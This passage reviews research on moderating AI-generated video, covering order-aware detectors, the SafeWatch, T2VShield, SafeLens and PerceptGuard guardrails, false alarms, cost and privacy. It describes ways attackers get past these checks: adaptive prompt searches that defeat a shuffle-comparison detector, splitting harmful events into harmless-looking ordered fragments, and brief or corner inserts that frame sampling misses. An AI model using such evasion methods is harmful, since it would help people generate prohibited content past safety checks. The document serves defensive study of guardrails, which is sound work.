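The easiest way to build a moderator that takes frame order into account is to give a vision-language model the frames in order and ask it about the whole video. Cao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, which was also their judge. They tested how well it could distinguish harmful clips that had passed the frame checker from shuffled copies of those clips.

The result is given as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen shuffled copy. Dense frame checking gets 0.50, the same as guessing, because a clip and its copy always receive the same score. The order-aware detector reached 0.74, and the ratings from the viewing study reached 0.84. The detector erred partly by labeling shuffled copies harmful. It did so for 54% of the copies in the viewing study, while a majority of viewers did so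 for only 11%.

This detector isn't yet a usable filter. The test included only clips that Qwen2.5-VL had already rated harmful, so the originals were bound to have high scores. Almost any change to clips chosen this way would lower their average score. The test also left out every harmful clip the model had missed.

A real service also has a different task, because its customers don't submit shuffled videos. It has to separate harmful clips from ordinary ones, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they neither limited false alarms nor measured them. Their viewing study is somewhat encouraging, since the model labeled none of the 64 harmless control clips harmful. With so few clips, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The controls also came from harmless prompts, not from thrillers or safety films.

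### When the attacker adapts

Cao and colleagues then changed their prompt search to work against the detector. The search now rewarded the smaller of two harm scores, one for the clip and one for its shuffled copy:

reward = min( h(V; c), h(V_π; c) )

A prompt could do well only if its clip looked harmful in both orders. The detector's AUC fell to 0.52, almost the same as guessing.

The AUC fell because the model scored the shuffled copies as harmful too, which is a smaller problem for order-aware moderation than scoring the originals as safe. A service would score only the original, and if it used the same harm score, it would still block a clip that scored high in both orders. To get past it, an attacker would need clips that people find harmful but the model scores low, and Cao and colleagues didn't search for those.

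They argue that harm can survive shuffling only if it appears in individual frames, where a frame checker can find it. For example, a close-up of fingers in a coat pocket shows a theft wherever it appears in the clip. They report that the attacker's success rate stayed near 30% with both checks in place.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret because they don't say how many clips it covers or whether it is a percentage of clips or of requests. Against the eight-frame check alone, their original search succeeded on 44.2% of requests for sequential actions but only 21.1% of all requests. So 30% could be a useful reduction if the first rate is the right comparison, or no reduction if the second is.

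An attacker could also learn to defeat a comparison with shuffled copies without putting the harm in any single frame. In the earlier clip that ends with a drawer full of wallets, each shot looks innocent, but together the shots suggest theft in any order. Clips like that could also pass the frame checker, though a moderator that scores the frames together might catch them.

### Harmful footage that video-reading models overlook

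A video-reading model works as a moderator only if it detects what is on the screen. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, inserted harmful footage that was always clearly visible to people into ordinary videos and asked five open models whether it was there. The table shows how often the models answered no, averaged over the five.

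| How the footage appears | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| In one corner, throughout the video | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Half-transparent over the whole picture, throughout | 93% | 82% | 93% |

One cause is sparse sampling. A model that receives 16 frames from a two-minute video gets one about every eight seconds, so a four-second insert can fall between two of them. But a randomly placed insert of that length would still include a sampled frame about half the time, so the models must often have received a harmful frame and failed to report it.

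Compression explains some of those failures. To save computing power, these models merge neighboring parts of each picture, which can erase something small in a corner. The models also make poor use of the remaining visual information when they produce a written answer. Cao, Song and colleagues compared one model with its own image encoder, using a simple classifier to read the encoder's output. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, but the encoder recognized far more of the harmful ones.

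Sampling should matter less for generated clips because they are short. Sixteen frames from a 15-second clip are only about a second apart. Compression and weak use of the images would remain problems, although newer and larger models may do better than the five in this study. The largest of those had 32 billion parameters.

A model may correctly flag a video but describe the prohibited content wrongly. In one example, a model recognized that a video of under two minutes contained a crime, but placed it at the 59-minute mark and described a woman in a hospital, when the inserted footage showed a theft. A human reviewer who relied on that description would look for the wrong thing and might dismiss a valid warning.

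### How three video guardrails choose and combine frames

Several groups have built guardrails to apply content rules to video. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the sampling problem in *SafeWatch* by choosing frames more carefully. A small network first divides the video into events, and the guardrail reads one frame from each. It then keeps only the visual details that seem most relevant to each of the provider's rules. Discarding up to 90% of the visual data reduced performance by less than 1%.

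SafeWatch averaged 72.0% accuracy across six categories of harm in AI-generated videos, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. But both of its shortcuts could cause it to miss harm that appears only across a sequence of frames. If the network treats a pickpocket's approach, touch and retreat as one event, the guardrail checks only one of the three stills. It may also discard a detail that matters only in combination with others, such as a hand that was empty a moment earlier, as irrelevant to a rule against theft.

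The video stage of T2VShield examines each clip at three time scales: the whole clip, segments of about 15 frames and segments of about five. For each segment, one model checks sampled frames for unsafe content, and another writes a description for a text classifier to check. The system blocks the clip if any segment fails either check. Checking short segments should help catch brief violations, but each additional segment adds another chance of a false alarm.

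When Liang and colleagues added this stage to a basic language-model defense, the attack success rate on 280 requests fell from 51.1% to 42.2%, or about 25 fewer successes. They count an attack as successful if it produces at least one violating frame, so the test is little help in measuring harm that no single frame shows.

They also tried GPT-4o as a moderator by itself, giving it one frame per second. The attack success rate on CogVideoX fell only from 55.6% to 47.2%, which is odd because GPT-4o also judged whether the attacks succeeded. Each remaining success was a clip that GPT-4o had allowed as the moderator but flagged as the judge. Either its verdicts changed between runs or the two setups differed.

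*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, May 2026) saves time by reasoning only about difficult videos. It samples at most one frame per second and passes the frames to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. A simple classifier then uses that model's internal features instead of its written answer. If the classifier is at least 90% confident, its decision is final. Otherwise, another model writes a caption for each frame, and Qwen3-VL-2B reasons about the video using the captions and the classifier's scores.

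SafeLens averaged 76.7% accuracy on AI-generated videos across the same six categories plus a "safe" one. SafeWatch scored 59.5% in this test, well below its own published score. One reason is that each category in SafeWatch's original test included some harmless videos, and correctly passing those raised the published score.

For sequence harm, the main danger is that SafeLens's first classifier could confidently pass a harmful clip because every frame looks ordinary. The clip might then never reach the reasoning stage. The main results for SafeWatch, T2VShield and SafeLens include no tests with shuffled or reversed clips, so they don't show whether any of the three can distinguish a theft from someone putting the item back.

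### Higher accuracy without better use of order

There is some reason to doubt that they could. Qwen3-VL, the model family behind SafeLens, even scored slightly higher on facial emotions with shuffled frames (0.554 instead of 0.551), according to *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*

Further training can improve a model's answers without teaching it to use the order of the frames. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (October 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 questions about videos from CLEVRER, a collection of computer-generated scenes of colliding objects. Before the additional training, the model answered 37.1% correctly with the frames in order and 40.0% with them shuffled. The best training method raised these figures to 46.7% and 48.6%, so the model still gained nothing from seeing the frames in the right order. In 38 of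 the study's 41 comparisons, the correct order gave no clear advantage.

Published benchmarks may not help a provider find a model that takes the order of frames into account. *IsoVRBench* (October 2026) tested nine models that score the quality of generated videos. They struggled most when the altered version of a video reused the original's frames, either shuffled or held still. The models' ranking on shuffled videos did not correlate significantly with their ranking on any of five published benchmarks, including two meant to test understanding of time. With only nine models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a provider would be wise to test any candidate moderator on pairs of clips that differ only in the order of events.

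### Computing cost and delay

Most of these checks take a few seconds per video. SafeWatch took 3.9 seconds and SafeLens 1.8, though on different hardware. In Liang and colleagues' tests, classifying ten frames took about 3.3 seconds per clip, describing the clip in words took 4.3, and querying GPT-4o took 5.2.

A few seconds of checking adds little delay to a finished clip, since each attempt in the SceneSplit tests on Veo 2 took about a minute. Computing costs could matter more to a provider with millions of clips, which is why guardrail developers try to reserve reasoning for difficult cases. SafeLens's classifier takes 0.04 seconds and its reasoning stage about five, so the average of 1.8 seconds per video implies that roughly a third of the videos needed reasoning.

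It may be possible to run these checks even faster. When Nahin and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 90% to 60%, the average time on their validation videos fell from 1.7 to 0.41 seconds, while accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that a guard without reasoning detected harmful responses better than a reasoning guard, in about 1/150 of the time. That study tested the answers of AI assistants that read images, not generated videos. These savings might disappear for sequence harm, which a quick classifier is more likely to miss.

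Delay is a bigger problem when people watch a video while the model is still making it. In the streaming experiment by Cao, Ding and colleagues, checking only selected parts let viewers see more than four times as many harmful frames as checking every part.

### Drama, news and safety lessons

A more sensitive moderator usually blocks more harmless videos as well. The SafeLens results show this trade-off clearly.

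| Model | Average accuracy | Safe videos correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, without special training | 38.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 90.8% |
| SafeLens, fast classifier only | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| SafeLens, complete system | 76.7% | 79.5% |

SafeLens had the highest average accuracy, but it flagged about one safe video in five. Adding the reasoning stage helped it identify more abuse and misinformation, and also raised the share of safe videos it flagged from 12.4% to 20.5%. (The average accuracy somewhat understates how well these models would work as filters, because a violent video that a model labels as extremist counts as an error even though a service would block it either way.)

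A service would need a much lower rate of false alarms. Suppose 1% of its clips are prohibited and its moderator catches 90% of them. To block no more than one harmless clip for each prohibited clip it blocks, the moderator can flag only about 0.9% of the harmless clips.

A check that reads the order of events would avoid some mistakes, such as blocking a clip of a man returning a wallet. It wouldn't help with a safety film for builders in which a man leans too far from a ladder and falls, because a clip that presents the same accident as entertainment could have the same frames in the same order. The two differ in purpose, which might be clear from narration or the surrounding scenes, but a four-second clip may contain neither. News reconstructions and crime dramas raise the same problem. For less serious harms, a provider could send doubtful clips to a human reviewer instead of blocking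 them automatically.

SafeWatch's data, from Chen, Pinto and colleagues, includes "hard benign" videos, which people easily recognize as safe but guardrails tend to flag. Testing an order-aware moderator on a similar collection of film scenes, news reconstructions and safety lessons would give a much better estimate of how often it would wrongly flag honest users' videos. Neither the guardrail studies nor Cao and colleagues report such a test.

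### Checking a storyboard before making the video

If a user submits all the shots together, the service can check the sequence before it generates anything. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of check in *Multi2AV-Safety*, using requests that combine text, pictures, sound and video. In 725 of them, the researchers split a harmful event into ordered fragments so that each input looked harmless alone.

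| Guard | Split requests caught | Open requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% | 73.8% | 10.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 52.1% | 85.9% | 24.0% |
| PerceptGuard | 91.7% | 85.4% | 8.6% |

All three guards received the complete request, but the two existing ones missed about half of the split requests. PerceptGuard, which Jiang and colleagues trained for this task, did far better and raised fewer false alarms. Part of its training teaches it to combine evidence. When every input is harmless alone but the combination is harmful, the training penalizes the model unless

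risk of the whole ≥ highest risk of any part + 0.2

If three shots with risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 form a harmful combination, the whole request should score at least 0.30. If the combination is harmless, the whole should score no more than 0.05 above the riskiest shot, which discourages the model from rating every storyboard as risky.

PerceptGuard was also trained to recognize the same four types of attack that appear in the benchmark, including split requests, so its 91.7% score could fall against a new type. Like any check on the request, it can't examine the finished video. Jiang and colleagues found that AI models often struggled to judge finished videos. Three AI judges all agreed on only 62% of them and sometimes missed harm that came from combining sound and pictures, so the researchers relied on human experts. A moderator that reads only frames would also miss that kind of harm.

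### Checking a user's successive clips

When a user extends a video step by step, an order-aware moderator can check the joined clip. Separate clips are much harder to check because the service doesn't know which ones the user will combine or in what order. Someone who makes 20 clips in a day could choose and order three of them in 6,840 ways. Checking every arrangement would take a lot of computation, and even a tiny false-alarm rate per arrangement would flag many honest users. The service could limit the check to clips with the same person or place, but filmmakers often make many shots of the same character.

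This kind of check also reduces users' privacy, because the service has to keep a history of each user's prompts and videos. That history may include unreleased scripts, pictures of relatives or a company's product plans. A leak would expose all of it, and employees who review flagged accounts would see some of it. A mandatory safety log would limit developers' ability to turn off storage on Google Cloud.

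A provider could reduce the risk by keeping short descriptions of the clips instead of the footage and deleting them after a few days. But a description might leave out a detail that only becomes important later. In the bicycle story, if the description left out the lock on the ground, the moderator would have no reason to suspect that the man riding away had stolen the bicycle. More detailed descriptions would preserve such clues but also reveal more about the user. Even a complete history would miss clips from another service that the user adds in a video editor, so a provider would have to decide whether the partial protection justifies keeping everyone's records.
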